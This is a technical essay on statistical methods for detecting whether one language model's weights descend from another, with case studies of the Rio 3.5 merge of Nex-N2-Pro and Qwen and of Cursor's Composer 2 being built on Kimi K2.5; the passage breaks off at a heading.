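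Both companies had released their weights, and the two models' attention matrices have the same dimensions, so an investigator could compare them weight by weight after correcting for any reordering. The baseline would be the similarity between mismatched layers, as in Sionic AI's revised analysis of Solar. If matching layers were far more alike than that, independent training could not plausibly explain the similarity. The investigator should run the same test on known upcycled models and on an independent model of the same size.

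A negative result would be harder to interpret. The longest continued pretraining in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark was 5.5 trillion tokens. Their method still detected the resulting descendant, but training on 13 trillion tokens could move the weights further from the original.

Huawei could provide better evidence by releasing its training logs and early checkpoints. A model with random weights assigns almost equal probability to each of the 153,376 tokens in Pangu's vocabulary, so its training loss should start near ln(153,376) ≈ 11.9 and fall gradually. A model that started from Qwen's weights might also begin with a high loss if it had a new tokenizer, but the loss should then fall much faster.

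A company could fake the logs, so outsiders would need a series of checkpoints that connects the random initialization to the released weights. They could then compare Qwen2.5-14B with the earliest checkpoints, saved before trillions of tokens of training had obscured any resemblance.

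## Weight comparisons tried on models of known parentage

Ko and HonestAGI both based their accusations on measures whose error rates nobody had established. Other researchers have built stronger tests and checked them on models whose origins are public. For their baselines, Zhu and colleagues compare a model with shuffled copies of itself, while Zeng and colleagues compare related pairs of models with unrelated pairs.

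### Why shuffled copies make a fair baseline

In the shuffling test, the investigator repeatedly reorders one model's hidden units at random, measures its similarity to the other model each time, and ranks the original similarity among the results. The p-value is valid only if, for independent models, the original order is no more likely to rank first than any shuffled order. Let θ⁰ be the base model's random starting weights and A its entire training process, so the released weights are θ = A(θ⁰). Let π be any reordering of the hidden units.

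1. The software draws every hidden unit's starting weights from the same distribution, so the reordered start πθ⁰ was exactly as likely as θ⁰.
2. The usual training rules treat all units alike. Training from πθ⁰ would therefore have produced the same final model with its units reordered: A(πθ⁰) = πA(θ⁰) = πθ.
3. The developer was therefore just as likely to end up with πθ as with θ. An independent suspect model carries no information about which of the two the developer got, so it should be no more similar to one than to the other.

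Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. With T shuffled copies, of which k score higher than the original, the earlier formula becomes p = (1 + k) / (T + 1). If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to hold any rank, so p is a valid p-value, meaning that its probability of being at or below any threshold α is at most α.

Only the base model has to meet these conditions. The suspect can have any history, so a developer who knows how its own model was trained doesn't have to trust the other side's account of the suspect. A training method that set each unit's learning rate by its position in the layer would break step 2. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, would also break it, but developers of language models rarely use dropout now, and Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the result that covers it. The training data don't affect the argument,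 because A can include any data in any order.

Zhu and colleagues separated all their related pairs of models from the unrelated ones by measuring the plain distance between two models' weights and ranking it among the distances to shuffled copies. Earlier researchers had dismissed the distance alone as unreliable, because some fine-tuned models lie farther from their base than unrelated models do from each other. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ranking puts distances from different pairs on a common scale.

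### A faster test and its results

Reaching a p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second statistic, whose distribution for independent models they could work out in advance.

The investigator takes one feed-forward layer from each model, measures the similarity between every unit in one and every unit in the other, and pairs the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible. In a descendant, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the exchangeability argument makes every possible pairing equally likely. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the result is to the original order:

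r = 1 − 6 Σ(m(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of hidden units and m(i) is the position of unit i's partner. A perfect match gives r = 1. For independent models, r varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(h − 1). Each feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, so the standard deviation is below 0.01, and even an r of 0.1 would be more than ten standard deviations from what chance predicts.

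The investigator then combines the layers' p-values. Because each layer's units can be reordered without affecting the other layers, the 32 p-values are independent if the models are independent. Fisher's method adds their logarithms, and −2 Σ ln(pᵢ) then follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom. If every layer had a p-value of 0.05, which is unremarkable for a single layer, the combined p-value would be below one in a trillion.

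Zhu and colleagues applied this to 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. By their documented history, 69 pairs are related and 141 are independent. Every related pair had a combined p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. The exact exponent means little because the formula for converting r to a p-value is approximate. The p-values for the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 would flag about seven of them by chance. An investigator could use a far stricter threshold and still detect every related pair.

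The test also confirmed the origin of Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive acknowledged that it had leaked. Miqu's p-value against Llama 2 70B was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, had values of 0.57 and 0.54. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. The dates help here, since Miqu appeared months after Meta released Llama 2.

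### A test that ignores the order of the units

The shuffling test misses a copy whose hidden units someone has reordered, though it still doesn't produce false positives. A test for use in disputes should be invariant, meaning that it gives the same score to every rearrangement of a model's weights that leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues get it from a feature of the feed-forward layers in Llama and many other models. Each hidden unit has two rows of incoming weights, called gate and up. For an input x, the layer computes

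D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where G holds the gate rows, U the up rows and D the outgoing weights, σ is a fixed function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Since the layer multiplies each unit's gate value by the same unit's up value, any reordering has to move both rows together.

The investigator feeds the same text to both models and pairs their units twice, once by how the gate rows respond and once by how the up rows respond. The score measures how well the two pairings agree. In related models, each unit should have the same partner in both pairings, even if the units have been reordered. In independent models, there is little reason for the pairings to agree.

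Invariance removes the built-in baseline. Shuffling one model's units changes both pairings in the same way, so every shuffled copy gets the same score as the original and the ranking is useless. No theorem replaces the baseline, because a unit's gate and up rows learn together and the two pairings could in principle agree slightly even for independent models. The evidence from Zhu and colleagues is experimental. Over the 141 independent pairs, the score was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a p-value would be, and for all the related pairs it was at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

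By the paper's count, the 21 models are six base models and their fine-tunes, so the 141 pairs cover only 15 combinations of separate training runs. This limits the evidence mainly for the invariant test, whose false positive rate is known only from those pairs. It hardly matters for the shuffling test, because that test's false positive rate follows from the proof.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the invariant test on Vicuna 7B, a descendant of Llama 2, after replacing its feed-forward layers one at a time with wider layers trained from random weights to imitate the originals. The test still linked every replacement layer to Llama 2, with scores of about 10⁻²⁶ or lower. But by the paper's definition, a layer that starts from random weights and learns from another layer's outputs is independent of it. So the test can respond to close imitation of a model's internal parts as well as to copied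 weights. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary distillation, which imitates only a model's final outputs, would also trigger the test.

### Finding the source of each layer

Because the invariant test works on single layers, it can compare models of different depths and widths. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B and 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, but pruning can take many forms. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 feed-forward layers in the 8B model with each of the 28 in the 3B model and counted a score below 0.0001 as a match. If the score behaves like a p-value, chance would produce about 0.09 matches among these 896 comparisons.

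The test matched all 28 layers of the 3B model to layers of the 8B model, in the right order. Only layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match, which suggests that Meta removed every sixth layer from the eleventh onwards. The test could also show which hidden units Meta had probably kept. The 8,192 in the first layer of the 3B model came from all over the original 14,336. The test matched only 13 of the 1B model's 16 layers, and the three without a match were next to each other in the later part of the model.

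The tests can also detect partial inheritance. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model with some layers from Mistral 7B. In its first block, the faster test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶ for the embeddings and 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the attention query weights, but 0.52 and 0.72 for the gate and up weights. A single score for the whole model would not have shown that difference.

### AWM: aligning two models before comparing them

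Zeng and colleagues' method, AWM ("accurate weight-matrix fingerprint"), also starts from the requirement of invariance. They worked out which changes to a model's embeddings and attention weights can leave its behaviour intact. For the embeddings, these changes are reordering the internal dimensions, flipping the signs of some of them and multiplying everything by a constant. The query (Q) and key (K) matrices can also be rotated in certain ways, because the model uses them only in combination and a rotation applied to both cancels out.

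AWM therefore undoes the reordering and sign flips, then uses a similarity score that rotation can't change.

1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and take each model's embeddings for them. This gives two tables with a row for each token and a column for each internal dimension.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every column in one table and every column in the other. Pair the columns off so that the sum of the similarities, ignoring their signs, is as large as possible.
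3. Where a matched pair has a negative similarity, flip the sign of one column.
4. Apply the same reordering and flips to one model's Q and K matrices, then compare them with the other model's, layer by layer.
5. Average the absolute scores over all layers. If the models differ in depth, first pair off the layers in the same way.

The score in step 4 is a version of centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be one model's aligned Q matrix, with a row for each internal dimension, and Y the other's. CKA doesn't compare the entries of X and Y directly. It uses the table XXᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair of rows in X, and the corresponding table YYᵀ, and measures how well the two tables agree after centring. A rotation R satisfies RRᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

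(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

The rotation disappears from the table, and the investigator never has to work out what it was.

The comparison takes under 30 seconds on a single Nvidia 3090, a graphics card made for gaming. It still works when the two models' vocabularies share only about 100 tokens, so replacing most of the tokenizer doesn't prevent a match. Zeng and colleagues also applied reordering, sign flips, scaling and rotation to five well-known models, and AWM matched every altered version to its original with a score of 100%.

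The test of unrelated models compared every pair within a group of ten models with about 7 billion parameters and within a group of ten with about 13 billion, 90 pairs in all. The average similarity was 0.49% in the smaller-model group and 0.26% in the larger-model group, and the highest was 1.5%. Even Meta's original LLaMA 7B, which has the same tokenizer as Llama 2 7B and nearly the same design, was only 0.81% similar to it. Sixteen fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2 scored between 96.6% and 99.99%.

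In the main test, Zeng and colleagues ran AWM and several older methods on the same 60 descendants used to test HonestAGI's fingerprint, which found 75% of them. The set has ten descendants for each of six kinds of modification. The table shows the share of descendants each method found at a 1% false positive rate, for all 60 and for the three hardest groups.

| Method | All 60 | Continued pretraining | Upcycling | Pruning |
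|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HuRef | 87% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity of all weights | 43% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| REEF | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

HuRef multiplies certain weight matrices together to form products that reordering doesn't change, then calculates their cosine similarity. It identified every fine-tuned descendant, but continued pretraining weakened the signal. The hardest case was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba trained on 5.5 trillion tokens beyond Qwen2.5-7B. Its HuRef score was only 0.57 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs, which is no evidence of descent, while its AWM score was 135 standard deviations from the corresponding average.

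That figure is easier to judge when converted to a similarity. The paper gives some descendants' scores in both forms, and these imply a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Coder's similarity to its base was therefore about 38%, far below the 99% typical of fine-tuned models but far above the 1.5% maximum for unrelated ones.

Llama 3.2 1B gave the weakest result. Its score was 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, but that corresponds to a similarity of only about 3.8%. The perfect detection rate therefore depends on a threshold between 1.5% and 3.8%, which an investigator could choose only after seeing the results. A threshold of 5% would have seemed just as reasonable beforehand but would have missed this model.

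### Why unrelated models can score above 80%

REEF compares the activity inside two models instead of their weights. The investigator feeds both models the same 200 or so texts, records the internal activity at a chosen layer and compares the two records with CKA. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the average similarity between unrelated models was 42% in the smaller group and 47% in the larger. Many pairs scored above 80%, and some above 95%. On upcycled models, REEF did no better than chance at distinguishing descendants from unrelated models.

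A later paper, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, traces part of the problem to the arithmetic of CKA. Suppose each record has n rows, one for each text, and d columns, one for each internal dimension. When d is much larger than n, rows of random numbers are almost at right angles to one another. Each table of dot products then has large values on the diagonal, where a row meets itself, and little elsewhere. Two such tables look alike even if the records have nothing in common. For random numbers, the expected score is roughly

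d / (d + n).

With 200 texts and 8,192 dimensions, that comes to 0.976, the value the paper reports from a simulation. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal reduces it to 0.001.

AWM uses the corrected formula, and its results depend heavily on the correction. Without it, random square matrices would score about 0.5. When Zeng and colleagues removed it, the average gap between fine-tuned descendants and unrelated models fell from 356 standard deviations to 18.

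The correction doesn't make REEF reliable, however. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* applies it to seven models from different series or sizes, none of which descends from another, and still finds similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. When the researchers replaced all the models' weights with random numbers, the similarity of most pairs fell to between 0.31 and 0.54. So training itself makes unrelated models more alike internally, probably because they learn similar tasks from similar text. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B even scored slightly higher against the separately trained Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

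Both papers promote rival methods, so their choice of test may favour their own methods. On Shao and colleagues' benchmark, which has more lightly modified descendants, REEF had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 on the 150 pairs used to test AWM. But both papers report the high scores for unrelated models, which have a clear mathematical cause. Sionic AI recommended HuRef and REEF for a fuller comparison of Solar and GLM. A high REEF score would have been weak evidence of descent, for much the same reason that the LayerNorm similarity was.

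### What ninety unrelated pairs can show

Zeng and colleagues found a threshold for AWM that produced no errors in 90 unrelated pairs, but that result alone doesn't establish that the risk of false positives is near zero, as they describe it. Even if the 90 trials were independent, a true false positive rate of f would produce no errors with probability (1 − f)⁹⁰, which stays above 5% until f reaches 3.3%. A false positive rate of about 3% would therefore remain possible.

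The trials aren't independent, because the 90 pairs come from only 20 models, and each model appears in nine pairs. A single model with unusual attention weights that made it resemble all the others could cause nine false positives at once. If the sample included no such model, the 90 pairs would show no false positives.

Ten models can form only five pairs that have no model in common, so the two groups together provide ten such pairs. With no errors in ten independent trials, the upper limit on f is 26%. That limit is too high, because the other 80 pairs add some information. The effective sample size is between 10 and 90, but the paper doesn't provide enough detail to calculate it.

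The size of the gap between descendants' scores and those of unrelated pairs is better evidence than the number of pairs. Most descendants scored above 90%, while no unrelated pair exceeded 1.5%. An unrelated pair that reached even Qwen2.5-Coder's 38% would be unlike any other in the sample. That is possible, but AWM should give independent models low scores, because their weights start from different random numbers and nothing makes them line up. A score of 38% or more is therefore strong evidence of shared weights, although nobody can give a precise error rate.

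A score of 3 or 4% is less conclusive for Llama 3.2 1B, which is much smaller than its base and has a different width. All 90 unrelated pairs in the test set consist of models of similar size, so they don't show how high unrelated models with such a mismatch can score. The invariant test of Zhu and colleagues is more convincing for this model because it found separate matches for 13 layers, in the right order.

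The sample of descendants is also less varied than it seems. Half of the 60 come from Llama 2. Six of the ten pruned models come from a single project, Sheared LLaMA, and include successive versions of the same two models. Zeng and colleagues also compared designs for the similarity score on these 60 descendants and held back no separate set for a final check. The 100% detection rate on this sample therefore probably somewhat overstates how well the method would detect new kinds of descendant.

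### How long the random start leaves a trace

All these tests depend on differences that go back to the random starting weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) investigated how long the influence of those starting weights remains detectable. It began with the finding that an untrained model, whose weights are still random, favours some tokens even when given random input. About 20% of the tokens account for 80% of its next-token choices. Which tokens it favours depends on the seed, the number that sets the random number generator.

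The test feeds the same random inputs to two models and finds the outputs with the lowest average values in both. For each of these outputs, it calculates a rank correlation between the models across all the inputs, then checks whether the correlations are higher than those between two sets of random numbers. If the p-value is below 0.01, the test classifies the models as having a shared origin.

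Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models from four different seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text. Each trained model matched its own untrained version, with p-values from 0.007 down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. In four comparisons between a trained model and an untrained version from a different seed, no p-value fell below 0.01, even though all the models had seen the same data in the same order. The rank correlation between a trained model and its own untrained version averaged only about 0.006, but it levelled off during training instead of falling to zero.

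Tong and colleagues also tested real descendants of Llama 2 7B. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴¹ for a finance model with 5 million tokens of further training, 0.0005 for a medical model with 48 billion, and 0.002 for Code Llama with 500 billion. All three pass the threshold, but the last two only narrowly, and they tested no models with longer training.

Code Llama began its 500 billion tokens of training from the finished weights of Llama 2, so the two models share everything Llama 2 learned as well as its random starting weights. These results therefore don't show that a trace of the random starting weights lasts through that much training. The direct evidence about random starting weights comes from small models and 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the training of a current large model.

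The p-values may also be too small. The tests treat the correlations for different outputs as separate observations, although they all come from the same two models and the same inputs. The baseline consists of random numbers instead of unrelated trained models. The comparisons between seeds are a check on this, but there are few of them.

Tong and colleagues report that older methods fail after training on very different data. They trained one of their small models further on computer code, and HuRef gave it a similarity of 0.12 to its base. They count this as a miss because it is below 0.8, but that threshold comes from REEF, whose scores are much higher. A model from a different seed, trained on the same code, had a HuRef similarity of 0.03. With a threshold suited to HuRef, the descendant might well have counted as a match.

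If two developers used the same software, architecture and seed, their models could start from identical weights without either having copied the other. Zhu and colleagues' definition would not count these models as independent. Rejecting independence therefore shows only that the models shared a starting point. A developer's early checkpoints might be needed to show whether that was a trained model or just a seed. There is no sign that this has caused a false accusation, and Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status.

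### Spectral fingerprints

Several methods from 2026 use singular values. Any matrix can be broken down into a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. The singular values are the sizes of the stretches. Rotating the matrix or reordering its rows or columns doesn't change them, so the models don't have to be aligned before they are compared.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, combine this with an idea from HuRef. They multiply attention matrices together so that changes which cancel out inside the model also cancel out in the product, then use the product's singular values as a fingerprint. They report that the fingerprint, which requires no test inputs, survives fine-tuning, pruning and added layers. But singular values discard all information about direction, so two otherwise unrelated matrices can have the same ones.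 A match is therefore less specific than one between aligned weights.

One measure in *Who Built This Model?* takes the square root of the sum of the squared singular values for each matrix, then correlates the resulting curves across layers. That quantity equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Because weights usually average close to zero, it is nearly proportional to their standard deviation. The measure is therefore close to HonestAGI's fingerprint, but it also includes the feed-forward matrices.

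In the paper's tests on more than 110 pairs of models, pairs that one developer had trained separately in different sizes, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, scored higher than pairs from different developers. The paper treats this as a strength, because its method is meant to identify families as well as descendants, and it criticises AWM for scoring such pairs as low as unrelated ones. For judging an accusation of copying, AWM's low scores are correct, because models can share a training recipe without sharing weights.

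## Rio 3.5: an undisclosed merge found in the weights

Zhu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues designed their tests to detect whether two models are related. In the Rio dispute, nobody doubted that the new model was related to Alibaba's Qwen. IplanRio, Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company, said so openly, but it didn't mention a second parent, which made up more than half of the merged model.

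Rio 3.5 Open 397B appeared in June 2026. It has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them on each token. A copy of its original model card, the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face, survives in another user's repository as IplanRIO's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*. The card presents the model as "frontier-class" and IplanRio as its developer. According to AkitaOnRails' detailed blog post *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), the card also said that IplanRio had post-trained the model from Qwen 3.5, meaning it had further trained the finished Qwen model.

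00INDEX (2026) made the accusation in a GitHub post on 14 June, writing for Nex-AGI, a Chinese lab connected with the Shanghai Innovation Institute. 00INDEX alleged that Rio was a merge of about 60% Nex-N2-Pro, the lab's open-weight model, and 40% Qwen, with no evidence of any training by IplanRio.

AkitaOnRails reports that IplanRio rewrote the card about an hour later and removed the weight files. The corrected card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, acknowledges the merge and apologises. According to the card, someone had uploaded the merged model instead of the final one, which had also gone through on-policy distillation. In this method, a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them.

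### Subtracting the common ancestor

Nex-AGI built *Nex-N2-Pro* on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, according to its model card. IplanRio credited that same Qwen model, so Rio and Nex would have had very similar weights even if IplanRio had never used Nex.

Suppose two developers fine-tune Qwen separately. Each changes the weights by 5% of their overall size, in directions unrelated to each other and to the original weights. The cosine similarity between the two finished models is

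1 / (1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.9975,

although the developers' changes have nothing in common. The shared ancestor accounts for all of the similarity.

The remedy is to subtract the ancestor, much as Sionic AI subtracted the average from the LayerNorm scales of Solar and GLM. Let Q, N and R be the weights of Qwen, Nex and Rio in any one tensor, and let α be Nex's share of the merge. If Rio is a weighted average of the other two, then

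R = αN + (1 − α)Q,

and subtracting Q from both sides gives

R − Q = α(N − Q).

The left side is how far Rio moved from Qwen, and N − Q is how far Nex moved. With α = 0.6, a weight that Nex-AGI's training raised by 0.010 should be 0.006 higher in Rio than in Qwen. If Nex-AGI's training did not change a weight, Rio should still have Qwen's value.

### Estimating the proportions

Real files won't satisfy the equation exactly, because software rounds the merged weights when it saves them. An investigator can estimate α by least squares. For each weight i in a tensor, let rᵢ be Rio's difference from Qwen and dᵢ be Nex's. The best α is the one that minimizes Σ(rᵢ − αdᵢ)², the total squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

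α = Σ rᵢdᵢ / Σ dᵢ².

This formula will return a number for any two models, so the investigator also needs to know how well the line fits. The cosine similarity between the two lists of differences measures that:

cosine = Σ rᵢdᵢ / √(Σ rᵢ² · Σ dᵢ²).

For example, suppose a tensor has only three weights, and Nex's differ from Qwen's by (0.10, −0.20, 0.10) and Rio's by (0.05, −0.12, 0.07). Then α = 0.036 / 0.060 = 0.60, and the cosine between the two sets of differences is about 0.995. Rio's weights are about 60% as far from Qwen's as Nex's are, in almost the same direction.

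AkitaOnRails gives Nex-AGI's results for four parts of the model. The last column is 1 − cosine², the share of Rio's squared difference from Qwen that the merge equation does not explain.

| Part of the model | α | Cosine | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 | 1.4% |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 | 1.8% |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 | 2.8% |
| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | 0.984 | 3.2% |

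Rounding could explain much of the remainder. Developers often save weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that typically changes a weight by about 0.15%. If Rio differed from Qwen by 1.4%, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the complete models, rounding alone would reduce the cosine of the differences to about 0.99. A little training after the merge could also have left a remainder of this size. The published figures can't distinguish rounding from light training, so they are stronger evidence against substantial training by IplanRio than against any training at all.

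The estimates also don't quite match the 0.6 and 0.4 recipe that Nex-AGI announced on X as "exact". Nex-AGI's own figure for the experts is 0.571, with a stated spread of 0.0016, so 0.6 is about 18 spreads away. IplanRio may have used different proportions, or a merging method more complicated than a plain average. Either way, Nex's share is above one half in every part listed.

### What separate fine-tunes would show

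When two teams fine-tune the same base on different data in different orders, the cosine between their weight changes should be well below 1, and close to 0 if the training tasks have little in common. The estimated α should also vary across the experts, attention and output layer, because training doesn't change them by the same proportions in every run. The table compares independent fine-tuning with the other ways IplanRio could have made Rio.

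| How IplanRio could have made Rio | Expected α | Expected cosine of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Qwen separately | Varies between parts, often near 0 | Well below 1 |
| Fine-tuning Nex | Near 1 | Below 1, and lower after longer training |
| Merging Nex and Qwen | Nex's share, in every part | Close to 1 |
| Merging, then training substantially | Near Nex's share at first | Falls as training continues |

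Nex-AGI's figures fit the simple merge. To produce them by separate training, IplanRio would have had to move Qwen's weights in almost exactly the direction that Nex-AGI did, stopping at 57 to 59% of the distance in every part of the model. Using similar data would make the two sets of changes more alike, but it probably wouldn't make them match this closely.

A longer version of the accusation, 00INDEX's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), gives the strength of the match as "thousands of standard deviations". The arithmetic is plausible. If two lists of 8 million numbers are unrelated, their cosine similarity varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√8,000,000, or about 0.00035. A cosine similarity of 0.99 would then be about 2,800 standard deviations above 0.

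But this baseline assumes that separate fine-tunes move in unrelated directions. Two teams teaching Qwen to write code might well push many of the same weights the same way, and with millions of weights, even a cosine of 0.1 would be hundreds of standard deviations from zero. Other fine-tunes of the same Qwen model are better controls. 00INDEX reports that they can't be explained as mixtures in this way, but neither it nor AkitaOnRails gives the figures. The evidence for a merge therefore rests on how close the cosine is to 1 and how little α varies, and the number of standard deviations adds almost nothing.

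The equation also leaves the direction of descent open. It can be rearranged as

N = Q + (R − Q) / α,

so the same numbers would appear if Nex-AGI had taken Rio's differences from Qwen and enlarged them by about 75%. That would be a strange way to build a model, and IplanRio's admission rules it out.

### A model that called itself Nex

For further evidence, Nex-AGI asked Rio 120 questions about its identity. It first removed the system prompt, a hidden instruction that IplanRio's service added to tell the model it was Rio. AkitaOnRails reports that the model called itself "Nex" in 95 answers (79%) and mentioned "Nex-AGI" in 88. It never called itself Rio. It also described Nex-AGI's founding and, according to 00INDEX, recited the lab's custom backstory word for word.

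This is weaker evidence than the weight comparison because a model can learn a name from text. If IplanRio had fine-tuned Qwen on answers generated by Nex, the resulting model might have output Nex's name and backstory as its own without inheriting any of Nex's weights. Such answers can also get into training data by accident, when developers collect text that other people generated with Nex.

The zero for "Rio" suggests only that IplanRio hadn't trained the name into the model. A developer who had fine-tuned Qwen for other purposes might not have done so either. A single habit learned in training could produce nearly all of the 120 answers, so they aren't independent evidence of descent. More questions would measure more precisely how often this model says "Nex", but wouldn't show how it acquired the habit. A useful control would be to ask the same questions of Nex, Qwen and several models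 trained on Nex's outputs.

A model's maker can also hide this kind of evidence with little effort. IplanRio's system prompt hid it, whether or not that was the prompt's purpose. A copier could go further and fine-tune the model on a few examples that give it a new name, which would leave the proportions in the weights almost unchanged.

Still, the answers were a good reason to compare Rio with Nex. The equation can't be tested without a candidate for the second parent, and an investigator who knew only about Qwen would have seen what looked like an ordinary fine-tune. Rio's reasoning also showed traces of both parents. tarruda writes in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, the page for a quantized copy, that Rio usually reasons in Nex's terse style but sometimes switches to Qwen's.

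### Who checked the result, and what became of the final model

Nex-AGI ran both tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Anyone with the three sets of files can repeat the weight comparison, which needs only some arithmetic, but nobody seems to have published an independent recalculation. AkitaOnRails called the evidence strong but did not rerun the analysis, and tarruda repeated the 0.6 and 0.4 figures but noted that they were unverified.

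IplanRio's removal of the weight files made checking harder. Tarruda's version stores about 2.5 bits per weight, and such coarse rounding would obscure the small differences the cosine depends on. Other people probably have complete copies, since the repository's counter showed 190,694 downloads in a month.

The best confirmation came from IplanRio itself, which told the Brazilian technology site TecMundo that it had merged Nex-N2-Pro with Qwen (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*). The company defended merging as a way to get good results with little computing power. It didn't confirm the proportions, but unlike Huawei, it accepted the central claim about where its weights came from.

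The wrong-upload explanation is consistent with the weight analysis, which covered only the uploaded files, but it doesn't explain the missing credit. A distilled version of the merge would still have descended from Nex, so even a model card written for the final model should have named Nex. Gonçalves reports that IplanRio attributed the omission to human error.

Publishing the distilled model would have tested the explanation. Its weights would be R = αN + (1 − α)Q + E, where E is the change made by IplanRio's own training. An investigator could subtract the merge and measure the size of E. On 20 June, IplanRio was still promising on the model card to upload the correct model as soon as possible. Whether it did is unclear, and no test of a distilled version is known.

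The benchmark scores on the original card could provide another check, because if they came from a distilled model, the uploaded merge should score differently on the same tests. The scores alone aren't clear evidence of extra training. According to AkitaOnRails' reading of the card, Rio narrowly beat Qwen on some tests, such as MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (88.0 to 87.8), and lost to it on others, such as questions about videos (81.6 to 84.7).

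Where Rio did improve on Qwen, it could have inherited the improvement from Nex. On the AkitaOnRails blog's own programming test, Nex scored 83 out of 100 and the Qwen model scored 42. Rio wasn't tested because it was too large for the blogger's computer.

### What Apache 2.0 requires

Both parents carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify a work and redistribute the result, including for profit. IplanRio didn't need permission to merge the models. But Apache 2.0 sets conditions for anyone who passes on the original or a modified version:

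- give recipients a copy of the licence
- mark modified files with prominent notices that they have been changed
- keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices from the source files that apply to the new version
- if the original came with a text file called NOTICE, pass on the relevant attributions in it

IplanRio originally listed Rio under the MIT licence, which is permissive like Apache 2.0 but shorter. Apache 2.0 allowed IplanRio to license its own modifications under MIT, but the parts from Nex and Qwen remained subject to their original licence conditions.

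Leaving Nex off the model card was misleading, but it didn't necessarily breach the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no general rule that a model card must name the base model. Whether IplanRio broke the licence depends on which notices came with Nex's files and whether IplanRio passed them on with a copy of the licence. AkitaOnRails calls the omission a possible compliance problem and declines to call it plagiarism in the legal sense, noting that how software licences apply to model weights is still uncertain.

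Compliance would have taken very little effort. For the quantized copy, tarruda listed the licence as Apache 2.0 and credited both Nex-AGI and Qwen. tarruda also replaced Rio's chat template, the text that software wraps around each conversation, because the original contained misleading information about the model's training.

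## Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: a hidden base model behind a product

Nex-AGI could trace Rio's second parent because IplanRio had published Rio's weights. Anysphere, the American company that makes the code editor Cursor, launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and offered it only inside Cursor, which limited outsiders to black-box access.

Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), describes the model as "frontier-level at coding" and credits its improvement over the previous version to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, but the post doesn't name the one Cursor used. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January.

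### A name in the network traffic

A developer who posts as Fynn found the name within a day. When a programmer uses Cursor, the software sends each request to a server with a label that specifies which model should answer. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed this traffic through a debug proxy, a program that displays the messages passing between an application and the internet. The label on an outgoing request was:

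accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Most of the identifier is easy to decode. *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* identifies "anysphere" as Cursor's parent company, "kimi-k2p5" as Kimi K2.5 and "rl" as reinforcement learning. "0317" is probably a date, two days before the launch, and "fast" matches the name of the quicker variant that Cursor had made the default.

This label was good evidence because Anysphere's staff wrote it for their own systems and had no obvious reason to name another company's model unless they had used it. Other Cursor users could also repeat Fynn's check, at least until Cursor blocked it shortly afterwards. The label was not proof, though, because engineers can leave an old name on a new model or redirect a name to a different model.

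Fynn could have concluded very little from a label that didn't mention Kimi. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, and Cursor could have done so in moments without changing the model. Labels therefore can't be used to detect descendants reliably, even if they seldom name the wrong base. Nobody seems to have measured how often they omit the real base or name the wrong one.

The label also left out that Cursor had trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code, before applying RL. Fynn's conclusion that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" missed this step.

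### The matching tokenizer

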